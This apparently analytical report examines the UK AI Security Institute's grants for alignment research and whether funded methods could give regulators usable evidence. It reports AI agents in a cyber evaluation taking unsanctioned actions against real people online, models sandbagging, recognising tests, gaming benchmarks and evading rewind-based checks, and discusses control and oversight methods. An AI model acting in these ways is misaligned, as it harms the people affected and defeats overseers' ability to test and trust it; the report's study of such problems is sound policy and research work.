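# Government funding of AI alignment research, and whether it yields evidence a regulator could use

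## What is a government buying when it funds alignment research?

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Alignment researchers look for ways to build such systems and to check whether a given system is aligned. AI companies and philanthropic foundations have paid for most of this work. Since 2024 governments have begun to fund it too, most visibly the British government, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. No regulator can yet certify that an advanced AI system is aligned. The spending may be a sign that governments want a way to do so, but that depends on what the money buys.

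Alignment is narrower than AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes safety broadly as the mitigation of potential risks from AI, and notes that the British government counts deliberate harms as well as accidental ones. A chatbot that writes a fraudster's letters is a safety problem, though it may be doing just what its user asked. A system is misaligned when it departs from what the people responsible for it want. For example, a programming assistant told to make software pass its tests might delete the tests. If the assistant instead tries to fix the software and fails, the problem is its programming ability.

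### Can it, and would it?

A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do, whether or not it would choose to. An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. The difference is like that between testing whether a locksmith can open a family's front door without a key and testing whether he would do so uninvited while they were on holiday. Timing him on a lock of the same make would test his ability, but to learn what he would do, somebody would have to give him the opportunity and watch.

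Capability evaluations can reassure a government about weak models, because a model that is unable to cause a particular harm poses little risk of it, even if the model is misaligned. They reassure less as models improve, because once a model is able to cause the harm, the risk depends heavily on whether it would, which these evaluations don't test.

A test of how a model behaves can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves well because of it. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous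 capabilities could go undetected as a result, so the problem also affects tests of skill, where a model can underperform on purpose. But a tester can prompt or train a model to do its best, while there is no obvious way to get it to show how it behaves unobserved.

One exercise can yield evidence of both kinds. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a capability evaluation in which AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools, had to solve a cyber security challenge. The testers wanted to see what the models could do, so they gave them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. They ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The testers had not set out to measure what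 the agents would choose to do, but this result is rough evidence of it. The figure pools different models, and with some filters off, the agents were not set up as they are for customers.

### An institute that cannot refuse

AISI is the oldest of the AI safety institutes, which are state research organisations that study advanced AI, test new models and advise ministers. Its founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says its tasks are to test new types of AI, so that the state understands what each model can do, and to do fundamental research on keeping people safe. The institute took its present name in February 2025. In July 2026 it moved from the science department, which the prime minister was breaking up, to the Cabinet Office at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026),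 in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists both kinds of question among its research areas. It studies how much AI systems can assist with attacks (cyber misuse) and how reliably they behave as intended (alignment). But it has no decision to make with the answers. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market, whereas AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, has no legal power even to make a company hand over a model for testing, and relies on goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that "AISI is not a regulator". It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the public assessment of a model differs from the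 company's own.

A regulator that paid for a test would presumably intend to use it to regulate. If an AISI grant produces a test, AISI can use it to inform ministers and persuade companies, but Britain has no body that would approve or refuse a model based on the results.

### Grants, prizes and duties

A demand signal is an act by which a likely buyer or regulator shows researchers and firms what somebody will want and pay for. A government can send three kinds, which differ in what it pays for and who bears the loss if nothing works.

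A grant pays for the attempt, whether or not the idea succeeds. The state therefore carries the risk, but it needs to know little more than which problem it wants people to work on. A purchase or a prize pays only for a result. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea, and the Act specified how accurate the method had to be and the voyage on which it would be tested. Inventors bore the cost of failure, but Parliament had to define success beforehand. The state can also impose a legal duty, which requires firms to have the result before they may sell. The state then need not pay at all, because the law guarantees customers to whoever can supply the result. This is the strongest demand and requires the most knowledge from the state, which has to know that some method can satisfy the duty, since otherwise the duty amounts to a ban on the product.

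So a government that offers only grants may not yet be able to describe what it wants, or it may not want anything in particular. Governments fund research on black holes, for example, without intending to buy a product. A grant for alignment research is a demand signal only to the extent that its size, terms and persistence lead people to expect a customer later.

At the end of 2026, the British government called for independent checks on advanced AI but declined to make independent testing mandatory. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants other countries to accept. One is that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong", which is very nearly alignment plus a means of checking it. Another is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham asked the companies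 to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. About a week later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his reason, which was that Britain could lose access to technology developed in other countries if it regulated alone.

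This uncertainty matters to anyone considering building the method. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a think-tank study, forecast a global market of $276 billion by 2030 for technologies that assure users an AI tool is safe, secure and reliable. It also found that most of these technologies still needed research investment before they could operate at scale, and that regulation, technical priorities and demand were all uncertain. The forecast covers security, auditing and authentication as well as alignment, so it doesn't show what anyone would pay for evidence of alignment alone.

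### Five questions for a method

There is no official test for evidence of alignment, so this report uses its own standard to judge whether a regulator could use any method the funded research produces. The standard draws on safety engineering, where people have long had to convince inspectors that a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough.

Their usual instrument is the safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The standard British definition, in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term without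 enough of the discipline. The definition leaves open how good the evidence has to be. Five questions help to judge that:

1. Does the method state a definite claim?
2. Is its error rate known?
3. Can an outsider repeat it?
4. Does it hold if the model behaves differently under test?
5. Is it clear in advance what result would mean approval or refusal?

An inspector can test a claim that names the use, the setting, the harm and the limit, such as "This model, working as a programming assistant inside a bank, will switch off its own monitoring in fewer than one session in a million." Companies seldom make claims that specific, and one like "This model is aligned" is too vague to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on outside investigations of AI companies at the evaluation group METR, finds the companies' claims about loss of control "far too high-level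 and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

Once there is a definite claim, a tester can ask how often the test gets it wrong, either by passing a bad model or by failing a good one. Counting runs gives part of the answer. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 122 clean runs, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 2.5 per cent. The claim about the bank would take about three million clean runs. It is harder to measure how often the test passes a bad model, because that requires models known to be bad, just as measuring how often a breathalyser misses drunk drivers requires drivers known to be drunk. The only models known to be secretly misaligned are those that researchers have made so on purpose, and these may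 not resemble the ones that arise by accident.

Having outsiders repeat a test guards against the original tester's mistakes and against the tester being too friendly with the company. Cotra argues that other scientists cannot tell a good investigation from a bad one if the evaluator publishes only a general verdict. She concedes that commercial secrets limit what can be published. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face explained the method in an appendix but left out the prompts and the code. Outsiders also need access to the model itself, which in Britain depends on the company's goodwill.

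Car regulators have already encountered a product that behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced emissions during it, and researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust on the open road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could come to behave this way without anyone intending it. Cotra notes how hard it is to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. A method might deal with this by making the test indistinguishable from real use, or by relying on something other than behaviour, such as a proof about how training works. If it can't, its error rate is worth little too, because even three million clean runs are almost no evidence about a model that could tell they were tests.

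Finally, research can show that a model misbehaves in three trials out of two hundred, but somebody with authority has to decide whether that is a pass. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and held that a government accountable to Parliament must choose which risks to accept.

### The missing buyer

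A regulator licensing advanced AI would need methods that do well on these questions, and AISI does not think such methods are available yet. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

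AI companies carry out alignment research because a system that ignores instructions is a poor product. They have much less reason to build a test that outsiders can run and that could keep their own product off the market. An independent firm could make a business of selling such a test if developers had to buy it, but British law does not require them to.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A legal duty to prove alignment would currently require firms to do something nobody knows how to do. Without such a duty, or at least a purchaser, few people outside the companies have a commercial reason to work out how. A grant is the only form of demand a government can use before it can describe the method it wants, so if a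 buyer for evidence of alignment is emerging, the first sign would appear in grants.

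## How did Britain's AI Security Institute come to fund alignment research?

The government set up AISI shortly before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to examine, evaluate and test new types of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Within two years AISI had announced three grant schemes for outside researchers, but only one, the Alignment Project, dealt mainly with alignment.

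| Scheme | Announced | Budget | Usual grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | up to £200,000 | society's resilience to AI |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | misuse, critical systems, human oversight |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | over £15m, later over £27m | £50,000 to £1m | alignment and control |

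### From testing to safety cases

In April 2024 Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from the AI company DeepMind, joined AISI as a research director. The institute soon formed a team to work on safety cases. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that AISI later split the team into several because the work differed so much from one risk to another.

Developers broadly agreed about the danger of people using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and they had built safeguards that AISI could attack to see whether they held. When AISI began to study how people might lose control of an AI system, no developer had any defences in place. Its researchers had to simulate some, and then ran exercises in which one team defended and another attacked. Irving calls alignment "subtler still", and there was no finished alignment method for AISI to test, which helps to explain why it moved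 towards paying for research.

Irving also changed his mind about who should do that research. When he left DeepMind, he thought most technical safety work belonged inside AI companies, which have the most advanced models and work at the largest scale. He now calls this "a bad take", because the companies' safety teams tend to explore a fairly narrow range of strategies. He has a stake in the argument, since he announced in the same essay that he would leave AISI to found a non-profit alignment organisation. But OpenAI made a similar case when it gave money to the Alignment Project in 2026. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans.

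### £8.5 million announced, at most £4 million awarded

AISI's first grants had little to do with alignment. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, offered up to £8.5m for research on "systemic AI safety", or how society and its institutions can withstand the effects of AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of curbing fake images by targeting the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

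The scheme opened in October with £4m for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the UK government promised that the rest would follow in later phases, and said it had committed to legislate for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such a law might have created demand for safety research. The government did not repeat the commitment in its press releases launching the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project in 2025.

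More than 300 applicants sought the Systemic Safety Grants. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose 20. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the winners but gives no total for the awards. At no more than £200,000 each, the 20 grants total at most £4m, less than half the sum first announced. Most of the winners studied topics such as disinformation, hospital software and the skills of workers who use AI. In August 2025, AISI encouraged people who had missed out in the first phase to try the Alignment Project, in a set of answers for applicants titled *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

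### The Challenge Fund

In March 2025, a month after AISI took its present name, it opened a £5m Challenge Fund to universities and non-profits worldwide. The government presented the fund mainly as support for security research on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, but included human oversight of AI among the priorities. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the key open questions in technical AI safety.

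The AI Security Institute (AISI) at first intended to pay at the end of each project, once it had approved a final report, though it allowed part-payments in some cases. These terms were close to paying for results, and researchers would have carried much of the financial risk. Applicants objected that the terms were hard on their cash flow. Three months after the launch, AISI announced in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that it would pay monthly in arrears, so that a team spends its own money first and claims it back as it reports progress against agreed milestones. AISI said this would help smaller organisations in particular. The change suggests that a government that paid only for finished methods would have trouble finding university groups and small non-profits able to wait for the money.

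The fund had attracted more than a hundred applications by then. According to the government's notice on Contracts Finder (2025), it closed on 1 August 2025, two days after the Alignment Project opened.

### What the Alignment Project offered

AISI leads the Alignment Project, a coalition whose initial funding was over £15m, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (30 July 2025). The founding backers included Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, the AI company Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those that joined in February 2026, when the total passed £27m. Sources that give the figure as £30m have probably rounded it up.

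AISI asked for research on two problems. The first, alignment, is how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security. The second, which researchers call AI control, is how to prevent such actions when a system does attempt them. Neither problem includes how an outsider could check that a solution works, but a good project might produce such a check anyway, because its researchers have to convince other people that their solution works.

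Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1m, so the usual maximum was five times that of the earlier schemes. Amazon offered up to £5m of cloud computing credits, which let academics run experiments larger than their universities could normally afford. AISI also assigned its own researchers to advise the projects.

Companies could also apply, but British subsidy law could rule out a firm that had already received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three years. The fund therefore offered companies a route to venture capital, which is private investment in return for a share of the business. Venture capital investors need the business to find customers eventually. For a company selling tests of alignment, those customers would have to be AI developers, their clients or a government.

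Seven advisers guide the fund, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. Two others, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, favour mathematical proof. In a statement published by the AI Security Institute, Lincoln argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure", as when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test. A proof would help only if its assumptions held for real models.

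### From 800 applications to 60 projects

Applicants first submitted a short form with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had set aside one week to sort them. It shortlisted 101, and each shortlisted team then spent about a month improving its proposal with an AISI researcher. AISI kept these researchers off the panel that assessed the final versions so that they would not champion proposals they had helped to write.

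The fund chose 60 projects in eight countries from more than 800 applications, a success rate of just under 7.5 per cent. Among shortlisted applicants, 59 per cent succeeded. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

AISI evidently had more proposals worth funding than the original £15m could cover. OpenAI said its donation would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the current round could support. A low success rate alone would not show this, because the fund had invited applications from people who were only beginning to explore the subject.

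The mean of the 60 grants is £450,000 if they total £27m. In February 2026 AISI described the £27m as "available", which might have included money it had not yet committed. By August, AISI was reporting on its website for *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27m in the first round. If that total includes £5m of computing credits, the mean cash grant is about £370,000.

### Whose £27 million?

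British ministers announced the fund, but only part of the £27m is British public money. Three of the backers are British public bodies: AISI, the national research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which pays for high-risk science. The announcements give no breakdown between these three and the other backers. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the AI minister called the project "a funding consortium distributing up to £15m" without saying how much of that came from the Treasury.

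Only two contributions to the £27m have published figures: OpenAI's £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, and Amazon's credits of up to £5m. The British state can therefore have contributed at most £21.4m, or about £16m if the total counts the credits in full. The true amount is probably lower still, given the number of other companies, charities and foreign governments involved.

### What applicants had to promise

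The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every proposal to be relevant to alignment, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team able to deliver it. Usefulness to a regulator was not a separate criterion. Under "actionable", AISI asked applicants to consider how their research met "industry or regulatory needs", so a proposal could do well by serving AI companies alone. Under "relevant", applicants could offer insights for policymakers or fill a gap in existing knowledge. The coalition's other funders could also score applications by their own criteria.

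At an information session in August 2025, someone asked how the programme would make its results practical for regulators and developers. AISI pointed to its "actionable" criterion, which it said meant results should be clear, tangible and relevant to real needs. It did not mention consulting a regulator or setting a standard of evidence that methods would have to meet. It had some reason to be vague, since Britain had no licensing body for advanced AI whose requirements it could use. A stricter criterion might also have excluded the theoretical work that Goldwasser and Lincoln consider essential.

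Successful applicants could deliver papers, code, simulations, experiments, services or prototypes. They also had to write a final report, which AISI would check against the outcomes agreed at the start. Since a paper was enough, a project could presumably meet its terms even if the promising idea it tested failed. Researchers who could not finish had to notify AISI, and the funders could then stop the grant or ask for some of the money back unless the researchers had a good reason.

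AISI recommended that projects it funded directly should last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme overall. Several applicants worried that this left too little time to recruit. AISI replied that they could build recruitment into their timetables, and that it would pay for PhD students during a project but not for a whole four-year doctorate. In February 2026, the UK government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* to hold a second round that summer, but the round did not take place.

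Researchers keep the intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others. If a project produced a working test, AISI could probably pass it to a regulator without paying for it again. Publication is less certain, because AISI said it would settle any restrictions case by case and warned that projects with venture capital might have commercial information to protect. An investor might want to keep secret the details that outside scientists would need to repeat a test.

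## What do the funded projects study, and what evidence could they yield?

UK AISI published a research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, to show applicants to the Alignment Project which problems it wanted them to work on. The agenda divides the fund's two main problems, alignment and control, into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. AISI suggests that researchers go straight to their own field.

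The LessWrong version of *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* opens with information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can convey. Complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem requires, could work out when a weaker judge can reliably supervise a more capable system. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as observation. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* says economists could look for incentives that keep working as AI systems improve. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks how training shapes behaviour in unfamiliar settings, because a model can score well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. For more empirical work, UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for tasks that researchers can score, including tests of models that might try to deceive them.

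These disciplines produce different kinds of evidence. A theorist can tell a regulator that a check will fail less often than a stated rate if certain assumptions hold, and this claim may cover models not yet built. An experimenter can report how often particular models misbehaved in particular tests. That requires fewer assumptions about how the models work, but the figure may not apply to the next model.

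### Thirteen projects out of 60

The AI Security Institute described three projects when it announced the 60 winners in February 2026. Host institutions and a Canadian co-funder described eight more. Another two are known from research papers that acknowledge the fund: *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) and *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026).

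The table sorts these 13 projects by the main output each would give a regulator if it succeeded as described. Each project appears once, even if it has several outputs.

| What a regulator would get | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A proof under stated assumptions | 4 | checking a model by rewinding it (MIT); incentives for AI agents (Yale and MIT); guarantees for groups of agents (Toronto); human–AI interaction (Toulouse and Northwestern) |
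| A measurement of a model's insides | 0 | none |
| A behavioural test, or a way to make one more reliable | 2 | models' awareness of tests (ELLIS Institute); rare failures (Alberta) |
| A better training method, or evidence on whether one works | 5 | Scientist AI (LawZero); predictable training (Stanford); corrective training (Alberta); data on human preferences (Stanford); training on documents about good behaviour (Arcadia Impact) |
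| No direct evidence | 2 | a mathematical model of misalignment (Stanford); simulated physics data (Toronto) |

The other 47 projects are unclassified, and they include work on restraining uncooperative models. The 13 classified projects are not a random sample, since funders choose attractive examples and some teams publish sooner than others. The empty row therefore does not mean that the fund neglects the internal workings of models. One project was classified from little more than its title. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, calls the project by Smolin and Piotr Dworczak "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust". Both are economists, so the project seems most likely to produce a theoretical result.

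### Checking an answer by rewinding the model

Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A human expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for one training example.

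One existing proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge. Its guarantees assume that one of the two is truthful. Guan and colleagues do without that assumption by relying on the ability to save a model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first.

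Their method applies to long computations built from many small judgements. A trusted source, such as a human expert or a database, could settle each one. The model first produces all the judgements and the final answer. The checker then uses rewinding to confirm that the answer follows from the judgements, and checks a few randomly chosen judgements against the trusted source.

A few checks are enough only if the computation is robust, meaning that the final answer stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the judgements change. The answer can then be false only if more than that fraction of the judgements are wrong, and the chance that *k* random checks all miss the errors is less than (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. If *ε* is 10 per cent, 29 checks bring that chance below 5 per cent, whether the computation contains a thousand judgements or a billion.

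Guan and colleagues prove that a cheating model gets a false answer accepted at most a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Repeating the check lowers that limit. The proof uses no cryptography, which they consider an advantage because AI-discovered results are casting doubt on common cryptographic assumptions.

They also tried the method on computations with up to 67 million judgements, using a simple program that identifies handwritten digits from six pixels as the trusted source. The checker consulted it about 76 times in a typical run, and the chance of accepting a false answer was set at about one in a trillion. Checking became faster than redoing the whole computation at about seven million judgements, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. By the formula above, 76 checks give an error rate that low only if *ε* is about 30 per cent, so these computations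 were very tolerant of errors.

One judgement can decide the answer to many real questions. If a single email proves that the company broke the law, random checks would almost certainly miss it. The guarantee also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind. An agent with access to the open internet, like those in AISI's August incident, could presumably do so.

If its assumptions hold, the method has much of what a regulator would want. It tests a definite claim, has a known error rate and a clear pass mark, and still works if the model can detect that it is being checked. But the claim is only that one answer is correct, so a model that passes might still delete its user's files later. There is also little experience of using such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI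 company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### When a model gains by failing a test

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead people with private information and their own aims to produce the result the rule-maker wants. In an auction, for example, a seller can get a good price without knowing what each bidder would pay. Their project for the fund applies this approach to AI systems whose skills and aims are hidden.

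The project's first paper, by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, relies on the fact that a model can hide a skill it has but cannot demonstrate one it lacks. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides a skill by failing a test on purpose.

In their simplest setting, the right action is a number *θ*, and the human loses (*a* − *θ*)² when the AI chooses *a*. The AI prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Somebody tests the AI and then decides which actions to permit in use, much as AI companies decide how widely to release a model after evaluating it.

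Bergemann and colleagues prove that the value of the test depends on how bias varies with capability. If more capable models are less biased, the tester can do as well as if she knew each model's skills and aims. She can offer more freedom to models that show more skill, which gives capable models a reason to show it, and less capable models cannot copy them. If more capable models are more biased, she would like to restrict them, but they can escape the restrictions by pretending to be weak. The test is then useless, because the best she can do is set the same permissions for all models.

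A regulator would need to know which case applies, and she cannot learn that from the theory. Experimenters would have to measure how bias varies with capability in real models and show that those models respond to incentives roughly as the theory assumes. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised and the paper as preliminary.

They also consider a weak AI monitor that sets a stronger system's rewards. They construct rewards that lead the stronger system to do what the human wants, even if the monitor has an unknown bias of its own. But the monitor must be able to observe the stronger system's bias, for example by reading that system's written reasoning. A regulator who could reliably observe bias would already have most of what she needed.

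The project later plans to study what designers could gain by making AI systems forget, which rewinding requires. Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is also using game theory, to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Such guarantees would count as evidence only if someone could confirm that deployed agents satisfy the assumptions about their information and goals.

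### Making tests more reliable

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness complicates AISI's own alignment tests. The fund is paying for five researchers at a German institute to work on the problem full time for two years. Group leaders Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping run the project.

The ELLIS Institute (2026) promises to publish several tools openly. Benchmarks would measure how well models recognise tests, and probes would check a model's internal activity for signs of that recognition. Steering methods would alter that activity, ideally so that the model treats a test as ordinary use. The team also plans to release recipes for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it.

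For their results to count as evidence, the tools would have to reveal what a model does when it does not detect that it is being tested. Researchers could check this by training a model organism to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, then seeing whether a second team, unaware of the fault, finds it with the tools. Success would be encouraging, though a fault that arose by accident might be harder to find. The researchers would also have to show that steering stops the model from detecting the test without changing its behaviour in other ways. Otherwise, the result would describe an altered model that nobody uses.

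Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure, for example, takes about three million runs without a failure. Her project is one of four that Canada funds through the research organisation CIFAR. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each project receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

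Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events. Hydrologists, for example, estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records by studying how the frequency of floods falls as their size increases. An equivalent for AI might let a tester estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate from thousands of runs. Jiang would have to make such estimates for several models and then run some of those models long enough to check the estimates. The method would not help with a model that could recognise the tests, so a regulator would also need the ELLIS team's work to succeed.

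### Building models that are easier to trust

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, wants to build a different kind of AI system, called Scientist AI. Models learn from web pages that mix facts, opinions and lies. LawZero's system would keep track of where each statement came from and how far to trust it, so that it might learn that somebody on a forum recommends lying to customers without learning to give the same advice. One part of the system would propose hypotheses and another would check them. LawZero plans to train the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it is less likely to deceive anyone. The two parts would communicate in ordinary language so that people could follow the reasoning.

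A regulator could read those exchanges, but they would be evidence only if they contained the reasoning that produced the answer. LawZero could test this by altering a step in the exchange and seeing whether the conclusion changed. It could also plant false hypotheses and count how many the checker missed, since two parts trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Even complete success would provide no evidence about the models of companies that did not adopt the design.

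Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Training can end in many solutions, and it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether developers could use it to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

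If the optimiser works, a developer could say how likely training was to reach a given set of solutions. A regulator would want to know how likely training was to produce a model that deceives its users, and someone would first have to work out which solutions are deceptive. The optimiser would also have to produce models good enough for companies to want to use it.

Linglong Kong, another of the Canadian grant-holders, is studying whether developers can rely on further training to correct a model that starts to cheat after release. He will test a statistical method for making such corrections as problems appear, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where he and Jiang are fellows. He would have to show that a corrected model had stopped cheating in situations that the corrective training did not cover. If he found that correction was unreliable, that would be useful too, because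 a regulator could then refuse to accept a promise to fix problems later.

In a separate Stanford project, John Duchi, Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are studying what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The result could give a regulator a standard for judging a developer's training data, but the regulator would still have to test the trained model.

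### How 164 examples changed a model's behaviour

The clearest experimental result so far concerns alignment midtraining, an optional stage between training a model on a huge body of text and training it to be an assistant. In this stage, developers train the model on documents that describe how an AI should behave, hoping it will learn the principles and apply them in situations that no later example covers. Baines and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, tested whether models do this.

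The researchers invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained each model on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The documents affected the models' choices in later cases where the motives conflicted. The charter-trained model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

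The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 training examples (2 per cent) to favour the opposite motive and repeated the training. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it. The profit-trained model chose profit less often too, 46 per cent of the time. But in conversation, the charter-trained model endorsed the charter about as often as before.

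Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules they had read about but never practised. The charter had seven clauses, and the worked examples covered five. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

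The task is fictional, and the later training was much shorter than a company would use. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match current practice at leading AI companies, which publish too little for outsiders to know. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the result does not come only from tiny models.

A regulator could already use this finding to reject some evidence as insufficient. A company might point out that it trained its model on a written statement of good values and that the model endorses those values when asked. Two models in this experiment fitted that description about equally well, but one broke the rules most of the time. The company would need to show how its model acts when following the values has a downside. A regulator with access to the later training data could also look for examples that conflict with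 those values.

### Is the agenda too theoretical?

Information theory and game theory can seem remote from the decision whether to let a company release a particular model. Spreading £27m over 60 projects in many disciplines also leaves little for each one. Two of the 13 projects would yield no direct evidence even if they succeeded, though either might help other researchers build a test. Van Roy wants a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at the University of Toronto, is studying how AI models learn by using simulated particle physics data, where he knows the true answers.

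AISI chose this breadth deliberately. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the agenda concentrates on areas that AI safety researchers "currently underrate". AISI also wanted to attract people from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". Public money may also add more if it funds work that companies would not. AISI concedes that the agenda leans towards subjects its own staff had studied, particularly scalable oversight and debate. Applicants could propose other topics, but the problems set out in detail were in the staff's areas.

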